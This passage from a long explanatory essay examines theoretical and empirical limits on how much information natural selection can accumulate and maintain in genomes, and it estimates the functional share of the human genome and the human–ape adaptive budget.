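Worden claimed that the limit also holds in finite populations. Hledík shows that it doesn't, partly because Worden's measure, when applied to genotypes, can rise without any selection. This reason doesn't imply that selection can accumulate design faster. The measure is zero when a population is spread evenly over all possible genotypes, and rises as the population becomes concentrated in fewer of them. Twenty sites with two alleles each allow more than a million genotypes, so 10,000 organisms can't cover them evenly. Drift then narrows the population further, towards the descendants of some arbitrary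 ancestor, which raises the measure. Worden's limit does hold if there is no recombination and the population is so large that drift doesn't matter.

Fruit of Preterition also reaches a low figure, by treating selection as a signal and drift as noise. By this calculation, a population of *N* organisms can gain at most ½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *NV*) bits per generation, where *V* is the variance in fitness. With 10,000 organisms and a variance of 0.1, the limit is about 5 bits.

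But this formula describes a single line. If the same variance comes from 100 sites that recombine freely, each site is a separate, weaker line, and the total rises to about 170 bits. With 10,000 sites it's about 690. As the number of sites grows, the total approaches 720 bits, the same value that Hledík and colleagues' formula gives for one selected parent per offspring. The two calculations differ mainly in whether selection acts on one line or on many at once.

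### Learning costs and trait speeds

McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2022), in *The cost of information acquisition by natural selection*, also found Kimura's accounting too restrictive. In that accounting, a population must lose at least a certain amount of fitness for every bit it gains. McGee and colleagues let *E. coli* evolve with mutations in a gene for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and the results violated this rule.

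They replaced Kimura's cost with "regret", a concept from machine learning theory. Regret is how much worse a learner does than if it had followed the best available strategy from the start. For a population, it has a simple bound. Suppose the best type starts as one in 1,000 of the population and then multiplies by some factor. Whatever happens to the other types, the whole population ends up at least a thousandth as large as it would have been if everyone had belonged to the best type. The loss is therefore at most a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits, the same amount of information that Kimura would assign to the replacement.

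McGee and colleagues' bounds cover environments that change unpredictably and types whose fitness depends on how common they are. Their experimental results agreed with these bounds. They also conclude that no other method can consistently outperform selection at the problem an evolving population faces.

This is a strong result about efficiency, but it doesn't show that selection is fast in the way that matters for brain design. Regret compares a population with the best of its competing types. We can infer little from it about how soon mutation and recombination will produce a better type, or how many bits one genome will eventually hold. The result therefore doesn't provide an alternative to the figure of 1,400 bits.

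Physicists have also published "speed limits" for evolution, which are easy to confuse with limits on information. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2022) starts from a known limit on how fast a trait's average can change. Measured in standard deviations of the trait, the change per unit of time can't exceed the standard deviation of fitness. If fitness has a variance of 0.1 per generation, average height can shift by at most about 0.32 standard deviations per generation. The paper then separates selection from mutation, which gives a tighter limit in many cases where selection dominates.

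Neither version limits stored information. Average height could rise and fall at the maximum rate for a million generations and end up where it began, with no information gained. The model also has no drift, so its limit is the same for 100 organisms as for 100 million, whereas the limit on stored information differs by a factor of a million.

### Many weak sites

Selection can strongly affect a trait even when it has almost no effect on any single site that influences it. In a population of 10,000, a site where the better allele has an advantage of one part in 100,000 holds only 0.007 bits, so on its own it is practically random. If a million such sites each push a trait slightly up or down, a genome without selection would have about 500,000 of the better alleles, with a standard deviation of 500. With selection, it has about 550,000, which is 100 standard deviations higher and would never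 happen by chance.

Hledík and colleagues think much genetic information could take this form. They refer to the "omnigenic" model, in which sites all over the genome influence each high-level trait. Selection might act strongly on a few such traits but only weakly on each site. Their simulations suggest that less selection is needed to maintain information this way.

Counting bases is therefore a risky way to estimate the brain's innate design. The million sites together hold only about 7,200 bits. Counting 2 bits per site would overstate this nearly 300-fold, and ignoring the sites would miss it entirely.

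The amount of information also depends heavily on population size. If all 3 billion bases of a genome were independent sites of this kind, they would hold about 2.7 megabytes in a population of 10,000 and, with the same tiny advantages, about 180 megabytes in a population of 100,000. These totals are hypothetical, since neighbouring sites interfere with each other and nobody thinks that every base matters, but they show that a small population can lose a great deal of fine detail without its genome changing size.

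It isn't obvious how much of a brain's design could be stored in many weak sites. They seem well suited to graded properties, such as how large a region grows or how quickly its cells divide, but a rule that one type of nerve cell must connect to another may need a few sites that selection controls tightly.

Organisms may also need less information than their populations could hold. Hledík modelled gene regulation, in which proteins must bind only to the right places on the DNA. In these models, larger populations maintain more information and reach higher fitness. But selection also favours regulatory systems that achieve a given fitness with less information, because mutation and drift disrupt them less easily. If brain development evolved under the same pressure, its design may be compact even where the genome could hold a much longer one.

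## How much information can be kept against mutation

A population that gains information slowly can still accumulate a lot of it, as long as mutation doesn't destroy it just as quickly. The 25-megabyte ceiling rested on an assumption about how many errors each death removes. The number of errors removed per death depends mostly on whether the organisms recombine.

### The load of mutations

In 1937, J.B.S. Haldane worked out how much fitness a population loses to recurring harmful mutations. Suppose mutation spoils a good allele with probability *u* per copy, and the bad allele lowers fitness by a fraction *s*. If a small fraction *q* of the population has the bad allele, mutation adds about *u* to that fraction each generation and selection removes about *sq*. The two balance when *q* = *u*/*s*. The average loss of fitness is then *sq*, which equals *u*.

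Mild and severe mutations that arise at the same rate lower a population's average fitness equally, because selection keeps the severe ones rarer. This is the principle of "one mutation, one death". At the mammalian error rate of one in 100 million, an allele that lowers fitness by 1% settles at one copy in a million, and an allele that lowers it by 0.01% settles at one copy in 10,000. The second allele is 100 times more common, which exactly offsets its being 100 times less harmful.

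The geneticist Hermann Muller applied this reasoning to humans in a 1950 essay called *Our Load of Mutations*, and geneticists still call the lost fitness the mutation load. If each offspring has *U* new harmful mutations on average, and each mutation multiplies fitness by some factor below 1, then average fitness is e<sup>−*U*</sup> times that of an organism with no harmful mutations. *Evolution Chapter 23 Answers*, from the Evolution textbook, uses the same formula.

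With 100 million functional bases and an error rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>, *U* is 1 and average fitness is 37% of the maximum. An error-free organism then has to leave 2.7 times as many offspring as the average one, which a mammal can do. With a billion functional bases, *U* is 10 and the factor is 22,000. The figure of about 10<sup>8</sup> sites comes from this calculation. The limit is gradual, with every further 100 million bases multiplying the required number of offspring by 2.7.

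A commenter under *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* derived a more exact version for bacteria in which every mutation kills. If each survivor has *R* offspring, the population can sustain ln(*R*)/*u* sites. With two offspring per survivor, the limit is 69 million bases, or 17 megabytes. Another commenter pointed out that before modern medicine humans lost many children to miscarriage and early death, so a couple may have needed eight to twelve conceptions for two survivors. The limit would then be 139 to 179 million bases, or up to 45 megabytes. Even on its own assumptions, the 25-megabyte figure was accurate only to within about a factor of two.

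### Eigen's error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen found the same inverse relationship between error rate and genome length while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have stored information. In his model, one "master" sequence copies itself faster than the others, which all copy themselves at the same rate. Above a critical error rate, mutation spoils correct copies of the master sequence faster than it can replace them. The population then spreads over all possible sequences, and the information is lost. For sequences with 20 sites, the critical error rate is about 11% per site.

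Eigen and Peter Schuster concluded in 1977 that the maximum length of any self-reproducing sequence is inversely proportional to the error rate per symbol. Later authors presented this "error catastrophe" as a universal law. Altenberg (2019), in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, argues that it is an artefact of assuming a single fitness peak, with all other sequences equally fit.

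If each wrong base instead multiplies fitness by the same factor, there is no threshold. Each site settles into its own balance between mutation and selection, and the total information is the information at one site times the number of sites. One of Altenberg's examples has 10,000 sites and an error rate of 1%. If each wrong base lowers fitness by 20%, his formulas imply that about 95% of the sites carry the better allele and that the genome holds about 7,200 bits. Under the rule for fatal mutations, a population with two offspring per survivor could sustain only 69 sites at this error rate.

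Altenberg also built a fitness landscape with 15 sites in which the population flips back and forth between mostly one allele and mostly the other as the error rate rises. Genotype frequencies jump at four thresholds, but average fitness declines smoothly. Information dips at each threshold and then partly recovers, so a sudden change in which sequences are common does not necessarily mean that the population has permanently lost its information.

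The 7,200 bits come with two large qualifications. Average fitness in the example is only about 10<sup>−42</sup> of that of a perfect sequence, and the model assumes an infinite population, which always contains a few organisms with far fewer errors than the rest. A finite population without sex does much worse. Still, the example shows that more functional sites increase the load compared with a perfect organism but don't by themselves make the information collapse. Reasoning from "one mutation, one death" tends to conflate the two effects.

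### Deaths that remove many errors

Haldane's balance gives the fitness lost to mutation, but not the number of errors each death removes. The 25-megabyte calculation assumed about one error per death, but a death can remove many if some organisms have far more errors than others.

Recombination keeps the spread wide. One commenter in 2007 gave the example of two parents who each have one harmful mutation, at different sites. Of four children, on average one has neither mutation, two have one and one has both. If the child with both dies, one death has removed two errors, and the family has regained an error-free genome. A small asexual population that loses its last error-free member can regain an error-free genome only by a lucky reverse mutation. The errors then pile up one step at a time, which is called Muller's ratchet.

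The summary on LessWrong estimates how many sites selection can maintain. If the average organism has *n* harmful mutations, scattered at random, the standard deviation is about √*n*, so removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by roughly √*n*. New mutations add *U* per generation, so the two effects balance when *n* is about *U*<sup>2</sup>. The number of mutations can't exceed the number of sites *L*, and *U* is *uL*, where *u* is the mutation rate per site. Selection can therefore keep harmful mutations in check as long as (*uL*)<sup>2</sup> is smaller than *L*, which means *L* has to be smaller than about 1/*u*<sup>2</sup>, not 1/*u*.

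This is why Yudkowsky's simulation kept about 20 good sites instead of 10. Wei Dai's rewrite of the program showed the inverse-square law for error probabilities from 0.03 to 0.14, with 1,000 organisms and 1,000 sites. Yudkowsky suspected that the runs of 300 generations were too short, but 5,000 generations gave nearly the same results. With only 100 organisms, the population kept about a third fewer good sites, but the scaling was the same. When another commenter switched off sexual reproduction in Yudkowsky's program, the population kept roughly a third as many good sites, and the 1/*u* relationship returned.

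Yudkowsky found the inverse square baffling at first and wrote that none of the earlier arguments had predicted it. Wei Dai replied that David MacKay's equations did, after one change. In MacKay's model mutations can repair bad sites as well as spoil good ones, whereas in the program they only spoil them. With that change, and MacKay's gain of 0.62 √(*f*(1 − *f*)*G*) good sites per generation, the fraction of good sites should settle at

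*f* = 1/(1 + 2.6*u*<sup>2</sup>*G*).

For 1,000 sites and an error probability of 0.005, this gives 939 good sites. The simulation kept about 947. Each offspring in that run had nearly five new errors, and half the offspring died. The average number of errors stayed steady because the offspring that died had, on average, nine or ten more errors than those that survived.

MacKay had instead asked how much mutation a population can tolerate. In his asexual model, a population with 90% of its sites good can stay at that level with about 1.6 mutations per offspring, however long the genome is. With recombination, it can tolerate about 0.23√*G* mutations per offspring, where *G* is the number of sites. For 100 million sites that is 2,300, but a genome of that size gets only one mutation per offspring at the mammalian error rate.

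Recombination doesn't help with mutations that kill immediately. An embryo with a fatal mutation dies before it can pass the mutation on, so fatal mutations from different generations never gather in one organism. The number of sites where any change is fatal is therefore still limited to order 1/*u*.

### How much Alice can tell Bob

MacKay and Wei Dai counted good sites, but a genome can have many good sites and still hold few bits. Watkins calculated the information itself. In Watkins's example, Alice, a prisoner, breeds fruit flies to send Bob a message in the genome of a single fly. She chooses a target sequence of *L* sites with two alleles each. In every generation she breeds from the half of the flies that match the target best, and mutation flips each site with probability *u*. After many generations, selection and mutation balance. The information is the number of bits Bob can then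 read from one fly.

A child has no new errors with probability e<sup>−*Lu*</sup>. If this is more than one half, Alice can fill the whole breeding half with perfect copies, and Bob receives all *L* bits. A genome is short enough for this if *L* is less than ln(2)/*u*, which is 69 million bits, or 8.7 megabytes, at the mammalian error rate. This is Eigen's limit again, and it applies with or without sex.

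For a longer genome, some errors are always present, and Watkins balances the errors that mutation adds against those that selection removes. Let *p* be the fraction of sites that match the target. Mutation lowers *p* by 2*u*(*p* − ½) per generation, because it spoils more good sites than it repairs. To keep the mathematics simple, Watkins lets a child inherit each site from a different parent, so that all sites are independent. The standard deviation of *p* among the flies is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*L*), and breeding from the better half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations. Setting the loss equal to the gain gives

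2*u*(*p* − ½) = 0.8 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*L*).

We can treat a genome with the storage capacity of ours as 6 billion sites of 1 bit each. With an error rate of 10<sup>−8</sup> per site, each child has 60 new errors. By the equation, about 5,650 sites are wrong at equilibrium, or one in a million, and selection keeps the rest correct. As a check, a random count that averages 5,650 has a standard deviation of 75, so breeding from the better half removes 0.8 × 75 = 60 errors, as many as mutation adds. Because Bob doesn't know which sites are wrong, he loses about 120,000 bits of information, or 15 kilobytes out of 750 megabytes. If each child has only two parents, as in MacKay's model, the number of wrong sites rises to about 9,400.

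As the genome gets longer still, *p* falls towards one half and each site holds very little information, but there are so many sites that the total keeps growing. It levels off at about 0.11/*u*<sup>2</sup> bits. At the mammalian error rate that is 10<sup>15</sup> bits, though a genome would need to be hundreds of thousands of times longer than ours to approach it. Watkins was most surprised that the largest message needs a genome in which every site is close to random. Scott Aaronson had considered error-correcting codes as a possible loophole, but doubted that real genomes had such codes. Watkins's long genome is in a sense one, since its meaning depends on the combined effect of many unreliable sites.

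Without sex, Alice can't combine the good sites of different flies, and the only variety comes from new mutations. Her best option is to breed the whole next generation from the single best fly. In a population of *N* flies, that fly is only about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average, and the information she can maintain is on the order of log(*N*)/*u*. To match a sexual population, an asexual one would have to grow exponentially with 1/*u*, which Watkins calls infeasible. At the 1% error rate in Altenberg's example, a million asexual organisms could keep roughly 2,000 bits, compared with 7,200 for an infinite population.

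Watkins also ran simulations with 500 organisms, two parents per child, and genomes of 10 to a million sites. At low mutation rates, the sexual populations maintained far more information than the asexual ones, but somewhat less than the formula for many parents predicts.

### What the six billion sites require

The formula assumes truncation selection with a perfect ranking, free recombination between all sites, and a large population. Watkins estimates that reaching the 1/*u*<sup>2</sup> scaling requires a population of more than about 1/(4*u*) organisms, or 25 million at the mammalian error rate. A smaller population loses too much of its variation to drift. Human ancestors had an effective population size of only about 10,000.

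Population size matters less than this suggests for a genome of our length. In the example with 5,650 errors, each error lowers a fly's chances of breeding by about 1%. In a population of 10,000, this disadvantage is about 100 times the level below which drift outweighs selection, so selection would still keep nearly every site correct. The 25 million organisms are necessary only for much longer genomes, in which selection barely affects each site. Even for those genomes, by Watkins's formula for small populations, 10,000 organisms could maintain nearly 80 times the storage capacity of the human genome.

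Perfect ranking also matters less than it seems. If each error multiplies fitness by the same factor, the 0.8 in Watkins's equation becomes σ, the heritable standard deviation of log fitness, and the number of errors becomes (*uL*/σ)<sup>2</sup>. When luck decides most deaths and σ is only 0.1, genomes of 6 billion sites in a very large population would each have 360,000 errors, or one site in 17,000.

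Weak selection and a small population together do more damage than either alone. With σ at 0.1, each error lowers fitness by less than 0.02%, which is close to the drift threshold for 10,000 organisms. Drift then spreads many bad alleles to the whole population, and about 3% of the sites end up wrong, which is 170 million errors instead of 360,000. But the genome still holds about 4.9 billion bits, or 610 megabytes, because a site that is right 97% of the time carries about 0.8 bits.

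Free recombination is harder to do without, because linkage makes selection at one site interfere with selection at neighbouring sites. In 2007, Wei Dai considered an extreme case in which parents pass on each of 100 chromosomes whole. Using a square-root argument, he estimated that such a population could withstand about 10 harmful mutations per generation. This is more than 1, but far fewer than the thousands that MacKay's fully recombining population can tolerate.

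### Information per unit of selection

Hledík and colleagues ask how much information a population can maintain for a given cost of selection, their measure of how unevenly genotypes contribute to the next generation. When selection is strong, it removes each harmful mutation soon after it arises, and maintains about ln(2)/*u* bits per unit of cost. When selection on each site is weak compared with drift, the figure is

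*N*/(*u*(1 + 4*Nu*)).

In a population of 10,000 organisms with an error rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>, strong selection maintains 69 million bits per unit of cost, and weak selection maintains about 10<sup>12</sup>. In very large populations, the weak-selection formula becomes 1/(4*u*<sup>2</sup>), which agrees with Watkins's scaling.

Weak selection maintains information efficiently for much the same reason that it gains information efficiently: it only has to bias which allele takes over. At a weakly selected site in a small population, everyone usually has the same allele, and while that lasts, the site causes no differences in fitness.

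To test this, they simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 freely recombining sites and a 1% advantage for each good allele. An organism had roughly 670 good alleles, compared with about 500 expected without selection. The population maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation, or about 71,000 bits per unit of cost, close to the 74,000 that the formula predicts for weak selection. Strong selection at the same mutation rate would have maintained about 1,400 bits per unit of cost.

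Weakly selected sites need little selection per bit, but each holds so little information that storing hundreds of megabytes this way would take far more sites than our genome has. Holding that much in our genome requires sites where selection is near or above the drift threshold.

The simulations also show where the formula fails. With 10,000 sites and free recombination, the sites behaved almost independently until the cost reached about 0.1 bits per generation. At higher costs, chance associations between sites made selection less effective, and extremely strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at every cost.

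Hledík and colleagues proved a general limit on the rate at which information can be gained, but they haven't proved one on how much can be maintained. They note that in typical species *N*<sub>e</sub>/*u* is much larger than the genome, so something else, perhaps the length of the genome, sets the limit. They also warn that linkage, epistasis and strong selection at some sites make information harder to maintain.

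Joel Peck and David Waxman addressed this problem for the first organisms in a 2010 paper, *Is Life Impossible?* Early life presumably copied itself badly, and by Eigen's reasoning it could not have held the instructions for the machinery needed to copy itself well. Their model measures the information in a genome by how far selection narrows down the possible sequences. Hledík and colleagues cite this paper and Watkins's for the finding that populations can exceed Eigen's limit, notably when they recombine. By Watkins's formulas, at an error rate of 1%, a short genome can hold 69 bits, and a very long recombining one can hold more than 1,000.

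### How harmful mutations combine in real organisms

A newborn human has about 60 new mutations, most of them from the father. Chris Rands and colleagues compared the human genome with those of other mammals and estimated in 2014 that 8.2% of the human genome is under purifying selection. Hledík and colleagues give 15% as an upper figure. About five to nine of the new mutations therefore fall on functional bases, and somewhat fewer are harmful, since some changes there have no effect.

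Suppose four of each person's new mutations are harmful. By the load formula, average fitness is then e<sup>−4</sup>, or 1.8%, of the fitness of a person with no harmful mutations. If humans had to make up the difference in births, each couple would need about 110 children. Some geneticists reason backward from the number of children couples can have to argue that the functional share of the genome must be small.

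But Warren Ewens's reply to Haldane's limit on replacing alleles applies here too, because nobody has a genome without harmful mutations. If each harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1%, people have an average of 400, with a standard deviation of 20. The best person in a million has about 300, and needs only 2.7 times as many surviving children as the average person, rather than the 55 times as many that someone with no harmful mutations would need. This result requires only enough recombination to keep the mutations scattered at random, not truncation selection.

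Truncation would make it easier still. In a population with a similar average of about 420 harmful mutations per person, selection would remove four per person each generation if the 10% of people with the most mutations didn't reproduce, because they have about 36 more than average.

Real selection doesn't have such a cutoff, but it could come close if harmful mutations are synergistic, meaning that each additional one does more damage than the last. The geneticist Alexey Kondrashov proposed in 1988 that this is why sex exists. In a large population without sex, average fitness is e<sup>−*U*</sup> times the maximum however the mutations' effects combine, because only error-free parents can produce error-free offspring. With sex and synergy, selection removes harmful mutations several at a time and the load is smaller. If there is more than about one new harmful mutation per offspring, as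 appears to be the case in humans, this benefit could outweigh the disadvantage of producing males, who bear no young.

The evidence for synergy is mixed. In 1997, Santiago Elena and Richard Lenski tested for it in *E. coli* bacteria with one, two or three random mutations. Many mutations interacted, but some combinations were worse than expected and others better, with no overall tendency towards synergy. In 2017, Mashaal Sohail and colleagues looked for signs of it in the genomes of humans and fruit flies. Rare mutations that disable genes were spread more evenly among individuals than expected by chance, as we would expect if selection acts especially strongly against individuals with many of them. This suggests some synergy among seriously damaging mutations, but it is weak evidence about mild ones, which are far more numerous.

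The mild mutations raise a puzzle, which Kondrashov stated in the title of a 1995 paper as "why have we not died 100 times over?" Selection can't remove mutations whose effects are below the drift threshold, so a genome should collect enormous numbers of them. If the effects of the 170 million errors in the earlier example all multiplied together, an organism with no errors would leave about 10<sup>13,000</sup> times as many offspring as the average one. No organism could leave that many, so the effects can't keep multiplying that far.

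Like the geneticist Brian Charlesworth, Hledík and colleagues answer that selection doesn't have to remove each mild mutation, because slight biases at many sites can keep a trait such as body size near its best value. A body with millions of slightly worse alleles can work well as long as their effects on each trait roughly cancel. Watkins likewise suggests that only some parts of the genome have to be exact, and that their length has a limit of order 1/*u*. Gene regulation and the body's development, he suggests, may respond to many sites at once and tolerate errors in most of them. He didn't know whether such diffuse codes would evolve by themselves or remain stable under natural selection. If they do, mutation alone is no reason to think the limit on innate design is far below the genome's storage capacity.

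## What sequenced genomes show

Mutation doesn't stop the human genome from holding a great deal of selected information, so finding the actual amount requires genome data. Biologists estimate it mainly by measuring how much of the genome selection protects from change.

### Conservation across species

Purifying selection removes many of the mutations that arise at functional bases, while mutations at bases with no function accumulate freely over millions of years. Biologists can therefore line up the genomes of related species and look for sequence that has changed less than expected from mutation alone. They estimate the expected change from the remains of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that once copied themselves around the genome and now almost never have a function.

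Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked for places where a species had gained or lost bases. Harmless changes of this kind fall more or less at random, so long stretches without any are rare. Genomes contain far more of these stretches than chance would produce, and the excess gives a rough estimate of how much DNA natural selection protects.

Genomes that have diverged less share more protected sequence, because DNA gains and loses function over time. Humans and mice share about 69 million bases of protected sequence, and humans and horses share about 111 million. By the paper's estimate, half of the functional sequence outside protein-coding genes is gained or lost within about 130 million years, while the same turnover in protein-coding sequence would take over a billion years.

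A comparison with another species misses whatever became functional after the two lineages split. Rands and colleagues corrected for this by extrapolating to zero divergence between species. They estimated that selection now protects 8.2% of the human genome, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2% (220 to 286 million bases). Only 2.2% has stayed under selection in both humans and mice since their common ancestor. The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional sequence stays constant over time, which Rands and colleagues don't try to prove.

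The Zoonomia project aligned the genomes of 240 mammal species and found a higher figure. *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues, 2023) reports that selection has protected at least 332 million bases of the human genome, or 10.7%. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) gives the same number of bases as 11.6%, because it divides by 2.85 billion bases instead of about 3.1 billion.

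The estimate is about a third higher than the one from 2014, and it isn't clear which is more accurate. Zoonomia had many more species, so it could detect weaker selection. But Ponting points out that its methods ignored differences in mutation rate between large regions of the genome. The minimum also varied between species, from 239 million bases in the mouse to 359 million in the chimpanzee. Christmas and colleagues could not tell whether species really differ this much, because they detected more conserved sequence in species with closer relatives in the dataset.

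*The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses variation among living people. Selection keeps harmful variants rare, so an excess of rare variants in part of the genome suggests that many mutations there are harmful. The paper estimates that about 9% of mutations in the noncoding genome are harmful, or 7.7% after correcting for a bias found in simulations.

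The 9% figure is a share of mutations, not of bases. Each base can change into three others, and a base where only one of those changes is harmful counts as a third of a base. More than 9% of bases could therefore be functional.

The same study shows that comparing species can miss many harmful mutations. The 5% of noncoding sites most conserved across primates contain only about 17% of the harmful mutations, and even the most conserved half contains only about 80%. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* likewise finds that selection in living people acts on regulatory sequences conserved only in primates.

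### Biochemical activity

A much larger figure comes from ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, a project that maps biochemical activity in the genome. In 2012 its researchers assigned a function to 80% of human DNA. They counted a stretch as functional if, for example, cells copied it into RNA or a regulatory protein attached to it.

Neither kind of activity shows that a change to the sequence would matter. Regulatory proteins recognise short sequences, and many of these occur by chance in a genome of 3 billion bases. According to Ponting, the Zoonomia team checked 15.6 million places where such proteins bind and found no conservation at 88% of them. The 80% figure is also hard to reconcile with the fact that half to two thirds of the genome consists of inactivated transposable elements, or that some lungfish have genomes dozens of times larger than ours.

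ENCODE's later work uses narrower categories. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) lists 926,535 candidate regulatory elements that cover 7.9% of the human genome. This figure and the 8.2% cover partly different DNA, so one doesn't confirm the other. Many of the candidate elements are poorly conserved, and half of the individual bases that Zoonomia identified as conserved have no ENCODE annotation. The number of candidates grows as researchers study more kinds of cells. *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026) lists 2.37 million.

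### An upper limit from harmful mutations?

Geneticists have also tried to calculate the largest functional share that a human population could sustain. Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, assumes that couples must have enough children to make up for the fitness that the population loses to harmful mutations. If *n* is the number of functional bases in both copies of the genome, and each suffers a harmful mutation with probability μ per generation, the required number of children per person is

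1/(1 − 2μ)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Historically, couples needed at most about 3.5 children to keep the population stable, so Graur rejects any value much above 1.8 children per person. With the lowest plausible μ, this limits the functional share to at most 15%. The article originally gave 25%, but a *Corrigendum* (2019) restored a missing factor of 2.

Graur's upper limit on the functional share of the genome reaches 15% only if he assumes that just 4% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful. His own best estimate, from protein-coding genes, is 40%. At that rate, even if only 5% of the genome were functional, a population would need about 24 children per couple. Graur acknowledges that if more than 20% of these mutations were harmful, the limit would fall below 2%, which is clearly false. He infers that harmful mutations must be a small fraction of the total.

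The calculation itself is more likely to be wrong, because it is open to Ewens's objection that nobody is free of harmful mutations. In *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) instead ask how fit the fittest person in a billion would be.

Let *n* now be the number of functional sites, *u* the rate of harmful mutations per site and *s* the loss of fitness when both copies of a site are bad. The average person has *m* = 4*nu*/*s* harmful mutations, each of which costs *s*/2 because the other copy is usually good. The number varies from person to person with a standard deviation of √*m*, and the luckiest person has about 5√*m* fewer than average. That person's fitness, compared with the average, is therefore about

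e<sup>5√(*nus*)</sup>.

With 10% of the genome functional and *s* at 1%, this is 1.9. If every base were functional, it would be 7.4 with *s* at 1% and 1.9 with *s* at 0.1%. A person with no harmful mutations in a fully functional genome would need a fitness of about 80 trillion. The formula assumes that harmful mutations are scattered independently across people, so linkage could make the requirement somewhat higher. Still, the result removes the main reason to think that mutation load sets a low limit on the functional share.

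Graur also doubts that synergy between harmful mutations gives much relief. Sohail and colleagues' evidence for synergy in human genomes came from mutations that disable genes, which made up only about 3% of their sample. For mutations that change an amino acid, about 65% of the sample, the number per person varied twice as much as expected, whereas synergy should make it vary less. But differences in ancestry can also cause this pattern, so it doesn't show that synergy is absent.

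### From bases to megabytes

At 2 bits per base, the estimates convert as follows:

| What the estimate counts | Share of the genome | Bases | Storage capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected in both humans and mice (Rands and colleagues) | 2.2% | 69 million | 17 megabytes |
| Single bases with clear conservation (Christmas and colleagues) | 3.3% | 101 million | 25 megabytes |
| All sequence now protected in humans (Rands and colleagues) | 8.2% | 253 million | 63 megabytes |
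| Minimum protected sequence (Christmas and colleagues) | 10.7% | 332 million | 83 megabytes |
| Upper limit from mutation load (Graur) | 15% | 450 million | 110 megabytes |
| Biochemical activity (ENCODE, 2012) | 80% | 2.4 billion | 600 megabytes |

Yudkowsky's ceiling allowed 100 million functional bases, and the best estimates are 2.5 to 3.3 times as high. The second row's almost exact match with the ceiling is a coincidence, because that row counts only bases that pass a strict statistical test, with a false discovery rate of 5%. Raising the allowed rate to 20% increases the share of the genome counted from 3.3% to 7.6%.

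The last column gives storage capacity, which is larger than the selected information because selection doesn't always rule out all three alternative bases at a functional position. In protein-coding DNA, Christmas and colleagues found clear conservation at 74% of the positions where every change alters the amino acid, but at only 18.5% of those where no change does. A count of whole protected stretches includes both kinds of position.

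Graur's figure of 40% for the share of changes to functional bases that are harmful allows a rough correction. If the harmful changes are scattered at random over those bases, each base holds about 0.6 bits on average. If they are concentrated at positions where every change does harm, the average is 0.8 bits. The 253 million functional bases that Rands and colleagues estimate would then hold 19 to 25 megabytes, and the 332 million that Christmas and colleagues estimate would hold 25 to 33 megabytes.

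The true amount could be even lower, because the 40% comes from protein-coding genes and most functional DNA lies outside them. Di and colleagues found that about four fifths of harmful noncoding mutations lower fitness by less than one part in 1,000, and some by as little as one part in 100,000. In a population of 10,000, a site under selection that weak holds almost no information. Many genes are also modified copies of other genes, so a complete description could be shorter than the sum of the information at every site.

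Sites under selection too weak to detect push in the other direction, but nobody has measured how much information they add in humans.

So the human genome may well hold about 25 megabytes of selected information, give or take a factor of two or three. The argument for a 25-megabyte ceiling was still wrong, and this match doesn't support it, because a genome can hold much less than selection could maintain. The estimate means the genome probably contributes tens of megabytes, not hundreds, to the whole body, including the brain.

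### The human and ape budget

A more direct use of the speed limit is to estimate how much new design separates humans from other apes. MacKay worked with about 400,000 generations since the split. At 1 bit per generation, that gives 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes, for the whole body.

Both numbers behind the 400,000 have since changed. Studies of complete ape genomes put the split from chimpanzees at around 6 million years ago, though other estimates reach 8 million or more. Ape and human generations last about 25 to 30 years, longer than geneticists used to assume. This leaves 200,000 to 320,000 generations, and the budget depends almost entirely on the rate:

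| Basis for the rate | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Haldane's one replacement per 300 generations | 0.05 | 1 to 2 kilobytes |
| The limit without recombination | 1 | 25 to 40 kilobytes |
| Weissman and Barton's limit from crossovers | 35 | 0.9 to 1.4 megabytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' general bound | 1,400 | 35 to 56 megabytes |

The last two rows are theoretical maximums, and a shortage of useful mutations would probably keep a real species well below them.

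Human and chimpanzee genomes differ by far more than a budget of 50 kilobytes could cover. In 2005, the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium counted about 35 million single-base differences and about 5 million insertions and deletions. If half of the single-base differences arose on the human side, they take up about 4.4 megabytes at 2 bits each, more than 100 times the one-bit budget. But drift spread nearly all of these differences, as the neutral theory predicts, so most of the 4.4 megabytes contains no selected information.

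Estimates of the number of adaptive changes are much smaller. Human and chimpanzee proteins differ by about two amino acids on average, or roughly 40,000 in total. Adam Boyko and colleagues estimated in 2008 that positive selection had spread 10 to 20% of these differences. If half of those arose in the human lineage, that would be 2,000 to 4,000 adaptive changes. Other estimates of the share range from almost nothing to about a third.

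Regulatory DNA probably contributed more adaptive changes than proteins did. Daniel Halligan and colleagues estimated in 2013 that wild house mice had at least four times as many adaptive changes in regulatory and other noncoding sequence as in proteins. If the same ratio holds for humans, the human lineage has had at least 10,000 to 20,000 adaptive changes since the split.

That is one adaptive substitution every 10 to 32 generations, compared with Haldane's estimate of one every 300. If the counts are even roughly right, human ancestors accumulated adaptive substitutions at about 10 to 30 times Haldane's rate.

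Sequenced genomes don't show that our ancestors gained more than 1 bit per generation. At 2 bits for each changed base, 20,000 adaptive changes make 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. Even on Kimura's more generous measure, which gives 14.3 bits to an allele that starts at a frequency of one in 20,000, the rate is between 0.4 and 1.4 bits per generation. Recombination would have allowed our ancestors to gain information much faster, but they may not have done so.

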